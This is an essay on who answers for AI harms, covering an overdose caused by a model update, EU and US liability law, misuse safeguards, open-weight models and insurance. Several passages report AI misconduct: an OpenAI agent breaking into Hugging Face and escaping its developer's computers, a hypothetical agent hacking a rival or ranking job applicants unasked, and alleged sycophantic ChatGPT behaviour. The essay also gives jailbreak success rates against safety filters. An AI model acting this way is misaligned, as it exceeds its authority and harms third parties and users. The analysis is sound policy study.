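Suppose the overdose happens after August 2028 and an update causes it. The old model left the dose blank if a note had no unit. On Monday the developer replaces it with a new version that does better on most tests but guesses when the unit is missing. The software firm runs its usual tests, which use only adult notes with complete units, and installs the new version on Tuesday without telling its customers.

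A nurse writes "5" in a child's notes, meaning 5 milligrams. An AI assistant takes this as 5 millilitres of a liquid that contains 10 milligrams per millilitre, and suggests a dose of 50 milligrams. A busy doctor approves it.

| | Could foresee | Could test | Could detect | Could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the new version guesses | Old and new versions on incomplete text | Similar errors among many customers, if its contracts let it look | The new version, for everyone |
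| Software firm | That hospital notes are often incomplete | Children's notes without units | A rise in the number of doses that doctors correct | The update, or the assistant at every hospital |
| Hospital | That its own wards leave out units | A sample of its own notes, if it knew about the update | The wrong dose, at the bedside | The assistant on its own wards |

The software firm had the best chance of preventing the error, because it knew that the model had changed and that doctors would use it to choose doses. The hospital hadn't heard about the update, so it couldn't test it. The developer knew that the new version guessed, but may not have known that anyone was using it for children's medicines.

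The developer had to give the software firm up-to-date documents on what the model can and can't do. It is less clear whether the developer also had to warn the firm before the update. Schnurr finds the Act largely silent on how companies in the chain should notify one another of changes, so the warning would depend on the written agreement between the developer and the firm. A good agreement would also let the firm stay on the old version until it had tested the new one.

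The software firm had to give the hospital instructions that stated the assistant's accuracy and limits, including how it handles incomplete notes. The new version handled them differently, which made the instructions wrong. The firm may also have needed a new assessment before it installed the update. It could argue that its original plan covered new model versions, but this update seems very hard to call routine, because the new version suggests doses where the old one suggested none.

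The hospital had a duty to its patients and the firm to provide better notes, because a deployer is responsible for the input data it controls. After the error, the hospital must suspend the assistant, warn the firm and keep the logs. The firm must then correct or withdraw the assistant and warn the other hospitals. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company that uses a model over the internet typically can't see the developer's logs, so the firm may need the developer's help to find the cause.

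Warnings from hospitals matter because a single hospital may see too few errors to recognize a pattern. If the fault affects one in 5,000 children's notes and each hospital processes 100 such notes a day, a hospital would see the error about once every 50 days and might dismiss it as an isolated mistake. If 200 hospitals used the assistant and reported every error, the firm would receive about four reports a day.

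An update to one AI system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. If the first company recalibrates its system, the estimates may become more accurate, but the alarms may become less reliable because their maker tested them with the old estimates. Each company could truthfully say that its own product works. Only the hospital is sure to know that the two systems are connected, so it would have to tell both companies and retest the systems together.

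### Which regulator would call on whom?

The health inspectorate would ask the hospital why the notes lacked units, and whether the doctor had the time and training to catch the error. The national authority for medical devices would ask the software firm for its test results and its reasons for not having the update assessed again. The AI Office would supervise the developer.

The software firm would report the injury under medical device law, because the AI Act leaves reports of physical harm from such devices to that law. It would have at most ten days to do so if the child died or became unexpectedly and seriously ill. The report would go to the device authority, so the AI Office might be the last to hear about a fault in the model. A pharmacy's app built on the same model could be making the same guess in the meantime.

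Under Article 75 of the AI Act, a national authority that can't get the information about a model that it needs for an investigation can ask the AI Office, which must supply what is relevant within 30 days. This helps an authority that already suspects the model, but it doesn't require the authority to pass on a report of what looks like one doctor's mistake. Device authorities should therefore probably send the AI Office every report that involves a general-purpose model.

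Health regulators remain essential even if the AI Office has far more expertise in AI. They know how dangerous a tenfold overdose of a given drug is, how wards keep notes in practice, and how often doctors make the same mistake without AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation, and a health regulator can make that comparison.

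Britain relies almost entirely on sector regulators of this kind, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. But in a 2023 policy paper that Teichmann quotes, its government conceded that no single regulator is likely to cover general-purpose models directly. A British health regulator could remove the assistant from hospital wards and still have no power to make the developer correct the model.

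### Agents that act without approval

So far the assistant has only made suggestions. Suppose the software firm turns it into an agent that orders medicines from the hospital pharmacy without a doctor approving each order. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the argument that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew of the risk and had the power to control it. The hospital would know less about the agent's risks than it did about the assistant's, and would have less power to control them.

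There is still a strong argument that the hospital should answer for what the agent does, because it chose to use the agent. Otherwise a hospital could reduce its legal responsibility by removing doctors from the process, when a safety law should encourage it to keep them involved.

Data protection regulators have held that an organisation that uses an automated system and acts on its output is responsible for the result. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. It argued that no person had decided to discriminate, and that it had simply understood the model poorly. The Dutch regulator rejected this defence on that principle.

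The law is usually more lenient when a tool fails, and liability depends on whether the user could have foreseen the failure and took sensible precautions. Regulators also tend to treat firms less harshly if they have followed their guidance. Under this approach, a hospital would have to show that it took thorough precautions, but would not face a heavy penalty for every unexpected failure. The danger is that a hospital that monitors its agent closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors it can plead ignorance. A regulator can correct this by making failure to monitor an offence in itself.

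In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) divides authority between developers and deployers by type of decision. Developers would control whether a model is released and which dangerous abilities it has, because they see those dangers first. Deployers would authorise each consequential action and keep the record of it. Wang gives them this role because a developer sees only a command, while the deployer knows what the command will do. In a hospital, for example, the developer's computers would receive an order for 50 milligrams of a drug, but the hospital knows that the patient is a child and which doctors may approve the order.

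For each action, Wang's record would show whether the rules allow it, when it starts, what the agent assumed, who approved it, and what happened. In the overdose case, the assumption would have been the most useful entry, because a doctor who read "unit missing, millilitres assumed" would probably have stopped the order.

Wang is promoting his own method for keeping such records, and he compares it with control by developers on criteria he chose, without an experiment. The division of authority is still sensible, and it doesn't depend on that method. Wang also addresses the objection that a single rule from the developer would be more consistent, since hospitals vary in competence. He answers that the developer can set a minimum, such as refusing any dose that would kill an adult, but can't know each hospital's patients and staff.

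Deciding which actions are consequential is difficult. If doctors had to approve every order, they would soon do so without checking. A hospital could instead authorise some kinds of order in advance. The agent might be allowed to repeat an existing prescription, but need a doctor's approval for a new drug, a dose change of more than 20%, or any order based on an assumption. Software should enforce these limits, since a written policy won't stop an agent from exceeding them.

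EU law is hard to apply to agents that take on high-risk tasks nobody gave them. Suppose a company gives its staff a general-purpose agent, and a manager asks it to fill a vacancy. The agent might rank the applicants, which is a high-risk use, although neither the developer nor the company had decided to use it that way. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited here, because it depends on somebody having changed the system's purpose. The agent may also use outside web services while it works, and their owners can hardly have signed a written agreement about a use they don't know of. The company that gave the agent access to the applications seems the best party to hold responsible, since it could have withheld that access.

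### Can a small clinic answer for a model it can't inspect?

Small deployers can fairly object that all this makes them answer for technology they can't examine. A clinic with ten doctors has no AI specialists and no access to the model's internals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why such a deployer may not know about a risk: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers may not know about the risk themselves, and some risks appear only when several companies' products work together.

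The clinic can still test the assistant without inspecting the model. It could run 300 of its own notes through the assistant and compare the suggestions with what its doctors prescribed. If the clinic found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1%, by the rule of 3/n. At two minutes a note, the test would take ten hours.

That is a reasonable way to find out whether the clinic's own notes cause errors, but an error rate of 1% would be terrible for dangerous drugs. The clinic would also have to repeat the test after every update. With monthly updates, 200 clinics would spend 24,000 hours a year on it, and each would still miss rare faults. With the same total effort, the software firm could test 60,000 notes per update and bring the bound down to 1 in 20,000. So it makes sense to hold the clinic responsible for its notes, its staff and its decision to keep using the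 assistant, and the firm responsible for errors that only large tests can find.

This division works only if the clinic gets the information it needs. Schnurr proposes that suppliers volunteer some of it, such as news of updates, newly found faults and serious incidents at other customers, because a customer can't ask about something it has never heard of. Suppliers would provide other details on request, such as logs during an investigation. If the information is too sensitive to share, a regulator or a trusted third party could check it instead, though Article 25 doesn't currently provide for that.

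Schnurr proposes that each supplier owe information only to its direct customers, who would pass it on. This is practical, since the developer may not know that the clinic exists, but a warning would stop at the first company that ignores it. Public warnings would therefore be safer for urgent faults. The think tank that published Schnurr's papers had support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large suppliers would benefit from having to inform only their direct customers.

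Contracts could fill some of the gaps, but a clinic has little bargaining power with a large supplier. Britain's financial regulator dealt with a similar problem by telling banks what their contracts must achieve. A bank that outsources its computing must make sure the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms.

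A health regulator could likewise require every hospital and clinic to get 30 days' notice of model updates, a list of known faults and access to logs from its supplier. A supplier could easily refuse one clinic, but not the whole health sector. The supplier would probably resist promising that an agent will never do anything unexpected, because it can't be sure of that.

Regulators can also supervise a shared supplier directly. Under a British regime introduced in 2025, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then submit yearly self-assessments, test how it would cope with failures, and take part in incident exercises. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, published in July 2026, expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year.

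Direct supervision would spare thousands of small customers from each asking the same questions, but foreign governments may object to another country regulating their companies. A developer could also face conflicting demands from dozens of national regulators. A version of the British regime for health care would need a different test for which companies to designate, because a model can suggest the wrong doses without any disruption to its service.

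## Who answers for misuse, and who pays for harm?

Better information from suppliers would prevent some injuries, but somebody has to pay for the others. In the hospital case, everyone who used the clinical assistant meant well. In other cases, a user may try to do harm, or a model may cause harm that nobody asked for, and different people are then responsible.

### Misuse, accidents and rogue agents

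Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to write to 10,000 pensioners, posing as their bank. The swindler committed the crime and should answer for it first. The developer's share of the blame depends on what it could reasonably have noticed. A single letter from a bank looks like ordinary office work, but the developer could notice a week-old account writing 10,000 of them, which looks like fraud.

The child's overdose involved no criminal. A court would ask which company supplied something less safe than it should have been, or used it carelessly.

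Nobody asked for the Hugging Face break-in either. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that no person directed the individual steps. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so it could not easily blame a customer. But suppose a shop tells an agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent breaks into the rival's computers. The shop chose the task, the developer trained the agent, and neither wanted a break-in. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who must pay in such a case, or how careful the companies have to be.

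A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar developers from arguing in their defense that a model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The Institute for Law & AI similarly advises Congress to ensure that a person or company answers for a model that acts without human oversight.

The line between misuse and accident is sometimes unclear. A suicidal teenager who asks a chatbot about ways to die may be breaking its terms of use, but is also the victim. In November 2025 OpenAI cited misuse in its defence against a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A developer that knows vulnerable teenagers use its product can foresee such conversations, so calling them misuse shouldn't end the case.

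### How well do safeguards against misuse hold?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also use filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. They can check who a customer is before giving access to risky abilities, watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations, close accounts and report people to the police.

Filters stop many harmful requests but still let some through. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters designed to block help with weapons on 10,000 artificial attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by about 0.4 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%.

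Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried. This was getting harder, though. Testers needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These results are about a year old, and both models and attackers have improved since. Anthropic held back its new frontier models in November 2026, which strongly suggests that it did not fully trust its filters.

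A low success rate isn't much protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 50 attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 20%. The person may then open a new account, so checking identities makes the other safeguards more effective.

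Reporting users to the police is harder to get right. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. Its monitoring flags 90 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the other users. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged are planning violence. Staff have to read the conversations before anyone calls the police, and they can make mistakes too. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 over conversations about violence, but decided that the danger was not credible and imminent enough to report. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

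A developer can see what someone typed but usually not what they bought or whom they met. Only the state can search a house, compel a bank to hand over records, or arrest and prosecute a suspect. It can also control dangerous materials, for example by licensing laboratories that handle deadly viruses and requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check their orders. These controls still work when a criminal uses a model with no safeguards.

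As of early December 2026, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both cover AI help with weapons and cyberattacks, but neither sets a minimum standard for filters or a general duty to report users to the police. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to look for it. Only China's rules include a broad duty to report users who break the law.

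### What does the developer of an open-weight model owe?

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't watch their conversations, close their accounts or withdraw the copies. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, often with little computing power.

Researchers can study open-weight models, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 proposal for licensed private oversight, judged that these benefits probably outweighed the added risks at the time, but that this could change. It warned that even a rule requiring only reasonable care could make developers of open-weight models pay for almost any misuse, because a victim could always argue that keeping the model closed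 would have been safer. The proposal would allow separate standards for these models.

The Future of Life Institute takes a much stricter position. Under its model bill, a frontier developer would remain liable for catastrophic harm for five years after an open-weight release, however careful it had been. Companies that only deploy the model would be exempt. Five years is a long time in AI, and few developers would release a very capable model on those terms. Supporters could reply that the rule is meant to prevent the release of models that could help someone kill thousands of people.

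The Institute for Law & AI recommends adjusting a developer's duties to whether a harm can be contained and remedied. For an open-weight model, that would move most of the developer's work to before the release. The developer should then test the model with its refusals removed, as a criminal might use it. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. A court could examine whether a developer had run such a test and acted on the result, without holding it liable for every later crime.

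Courts may be unable to hold foreign developers liable. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would require these developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before they could make a system available there. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a developer without an agent could not deploy its systems. That ban would stop a company from selling a service, but it wouldn't remove a model from computers that already have it.

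### Negligence and product liability

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the victim may not have to show that anyone was careless. Some activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that those who carry them out must generally pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful.

| Claim | What the victim must prove | The company's main defence |
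|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused the harm | It was as careful as a sensible company would have been |
| Product liability for a bad design | A defect caused the harm, which often means proving that a safer design was available | No reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the harm | The harm had another cause |

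The parents could sue for negligence over the overdose more easily if they could get the developer's test records, which show that its staff had seen the model guess at missing units. A design claim could rest on the software instead. The AI LEAD Act would make a victim prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced a foreseeable risk, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. In the version of the hospital case where an update caused the error, the old model left the dose blank, which would be strong evidence that a safer design existed. A victim of a new kind of failure that nobody knows how to fix would probably lose. Product liability for bad design is therefore less strict than its name suggests, although the bill makes an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable".

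Courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let a product liability claim go ahead. It did not settle whether the chatbot was defective. In a second model bill from 2026, on product liability, the Future of Life Institute says that laws written for physical goods have produced inconsistent results for software.

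Liability can improve safety before anyone is hurt. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that liability gives companies a financial reason to look and test for risks before release. Kierans and colleagues want a wider duty of care for frontier developers, because a general-purpose model can be dangerous whatever use its developer intended. They also argue that good documentation protects a responsible developer in court. But documentation can hurt a developer's case if it records a warning that managers ignored.

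### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. If the clinical assistant was defective, the child's parents could sue the software firm without proving that it had been careless. They could also sue the developer if the model was a defective component. The hospital only used the assistant, so a claim against the hospital would generally depend on ordinary negligence or medical law.

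The directive also helps victims prove their case when the company knows more about the product than they do. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this is likely. A company can't avoid liability by blaming an update it controlled.

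In most countries, a developer can still escape liability if the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence wouldn't help the developer in the hospital case, whose own testers had seen the guessing, but it might well help one whose model behaved in a way that no researcher had thought to look for.

Under the directive, another person's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what a company owes the victim for a defect in its product. A defrauded pensioner might therefore argue that weak safeguards against fraud are a defect, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so the directive wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial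 activity. If a firm builds a volunteer's free model into a paid product, the firm takes on the liability and the volunteer faces little risk of it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining cases by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and presume a causal link in claims based on fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that autumn. Victims not covered by the Product Liability Directive now depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

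### Eight American states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also accuse the company of giving life to "cyberhacking agents" (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026).

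OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. American courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making improvements.

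*Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) explains that the suits rest on consumer protection law. The states can therefore focus on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. They generally don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which would be the hardest part of a family's case. OpenAI's protections are a better answer to the claim that ChatGPT is dangerous than to the claim that OpenAI misled people about the danger.

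These are still allegations, but states have recently won large sums this way. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the suits began. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and California followed in November. Dozens of private suits were also in progress by October. Families may need to bring their own suits to get compensation, because a state may keep much of what it wins.

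### Liability bills in Congress

Eastland reports that the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and its former AI adviser, David Sacks, think existing liability laws would work better than new safety regulation. But the White House's March 2026 framework opposed holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, as The Fulcrum explains. These positions are consistent only if developers pay for harm from accidents and rogue agents but not from misuse.

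Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for rogue agents. The main US hacking statute, for example, punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and no person at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Imprisoning an engineer for an escape that nobody could have predicted would be harsh, so criminal liability should require at least recklessness.

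On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this most because they never agreed to the developer's terms and may not have known the agent existed.

The November outline of the SAFE AI Act relies on public enforcement. In its announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promised civil penalties for violations but did not mention a right for victims to sue. A penalty may deter a developer, but the money normally goes to the government rather than to victims. The bill allows stronger state protections, which might include liability laws.

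Older proposals would cover more ordinary injuries. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that misused or modified a system could be liable too, but it could ask the court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains.

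Whether a victim gets paid also depends on which companies have money. Suppose a court awards the child's family $3 million and finds the software firm half responsible, but the firm is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the family collects only $1.5 million. The Institute for Law & AI recommends joint and several liability, under which the family could collect the full amount from the developer or the hospital. Whichever paid could then try to recover the firm's share.

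Large developers can also use contracts to pass their losses to customers. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. This seems fair for faults that only the developer could have found, but a developer should still be able to recover money from a customer that removed the developer's safeguards.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

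*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a developer could volunteer for certification by a government-licensed private body, which would set safety standards and audit the company every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the company's models could not sue it for damages. The developer would lose this protection if it broke the standards or was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for an agent that escaped from the developer's own computers, as OpenAI's did.

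The argument is based on comparing AI to telephones and electricity. A victim of telephone fraud can't normally sue the telephone company, and according to the framework, AI will be just as basic to other work. Two further claims are that victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money, and that juries without technical knowledge would end up setting the first AI safety standards.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A telephone company doesn't listen to calls and can't rewrite them, whereas a developer can filter requests and decide what its model will help with. A model may also give a criminal a skill he lacked. But the framework is right that a developer can't pay for everything people do with such a general tool.

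Protection from lawsuits could easily make developers less careful. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and would prevent $40 million of harm from misuse. If courts made the developer pay for half of that harm, the system would save the developer $20 million, so the developer would buy it. With protection, the system would save the developer nothing, and the developer would buy it only if the private body required it. Failing to buy it might be careless without being grossly negligent. The bargain therefore replaces the courts' judgement with the private body's, and how well it works depends on that body's standards.

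Under the framework, if the government revoked a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that the body had certified would lose its protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lenient bodies. But the government might hesitate to use a penalty that could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

The bargain probably would not attract the developers that most need oversight. A careful company that could meet the standards for $5 million and expected $8 million in misuse claims would join. A careless one that expected $30 million in claims but needed $50 million of improvements would stay out, though its victims could still sue. If Congress adopted the White House position and protected every developer from misuse claims, neither company would have much reason to join.

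The bargain also leaves consumer protection law unchanged, so it would not have prevented the eight states' suits. It would help developers worried about those suits less than they might hope.

Other versions ask less of developers or offer them less. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers conditional immunity from liability if they publish information about how they train and specify their models (VentureBeat, 2025). This is a weaker bargain for the public, because a company can publish accurate information about a model that is still dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that could in principle encourage companies to be fully open, unlike the "stick" of liability.

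The framework suggests a more cautious version, which would fully protect developers only below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could prove otherwise. This would keep some pressure on developers to prevent the worst disasters. The swindled pensioners, however, could still sue only the swindler, who probably no longer has the money.

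A compensation fund would help victims. The framework cites estimates that they receive about half of the money paid out in American injury suits, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. Its bargain doesn't include a similar fund, but certified developers could pay for one. Developers whose systems are misused more often could pay higher fees, which would restore some of their reason to be careful.

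### Can insurance cover the largest losses?

Insurance can make sure a small software firm has the money to pay damages for an overdose. It may also improve safety, since an insurer might inspect a developer, offer a lower premium for better monitoring, and spread good practice among its customers. Critics reply that insurers sometimes charge too little to win business, and settle for checklists that have little effect on risk.

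Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. A developer that victims can't sue has little reason to buy liability insurance, so broad immunity would remove much of the market for it.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) warn against relying on liability or insurance to make AI safe. Insurers need past claims to set a price, and they have very few for frontier AI. Several large American insurers responded in late 2025 by asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

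The largest losses are a harder problem because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $20 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the company would expect to lose money by buying it. Requiring insurance for the full amount would solve this in theory, but no insurer could safely promise $500 billion. Insurers also depend on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year, and one bad model could injure customers everywhere at once.

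American nuclear law shows how much accident cover a government can require from private companies. Each plant must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. If that isn't enough, Congress decides what to do. The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima disaster will cost more than $150 billion, so a similar accident would cost many times what the American pool could pay.

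AI developers could set up a similar pool, which would give each a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But with about five frontier developers instead of more than 90 reactors, contributions of $2 billion each would raise only $10 billion. A government would have to cover the rest of any larger loss or leave victims unpaid, so it has good reason to require safeguards against such disasters.
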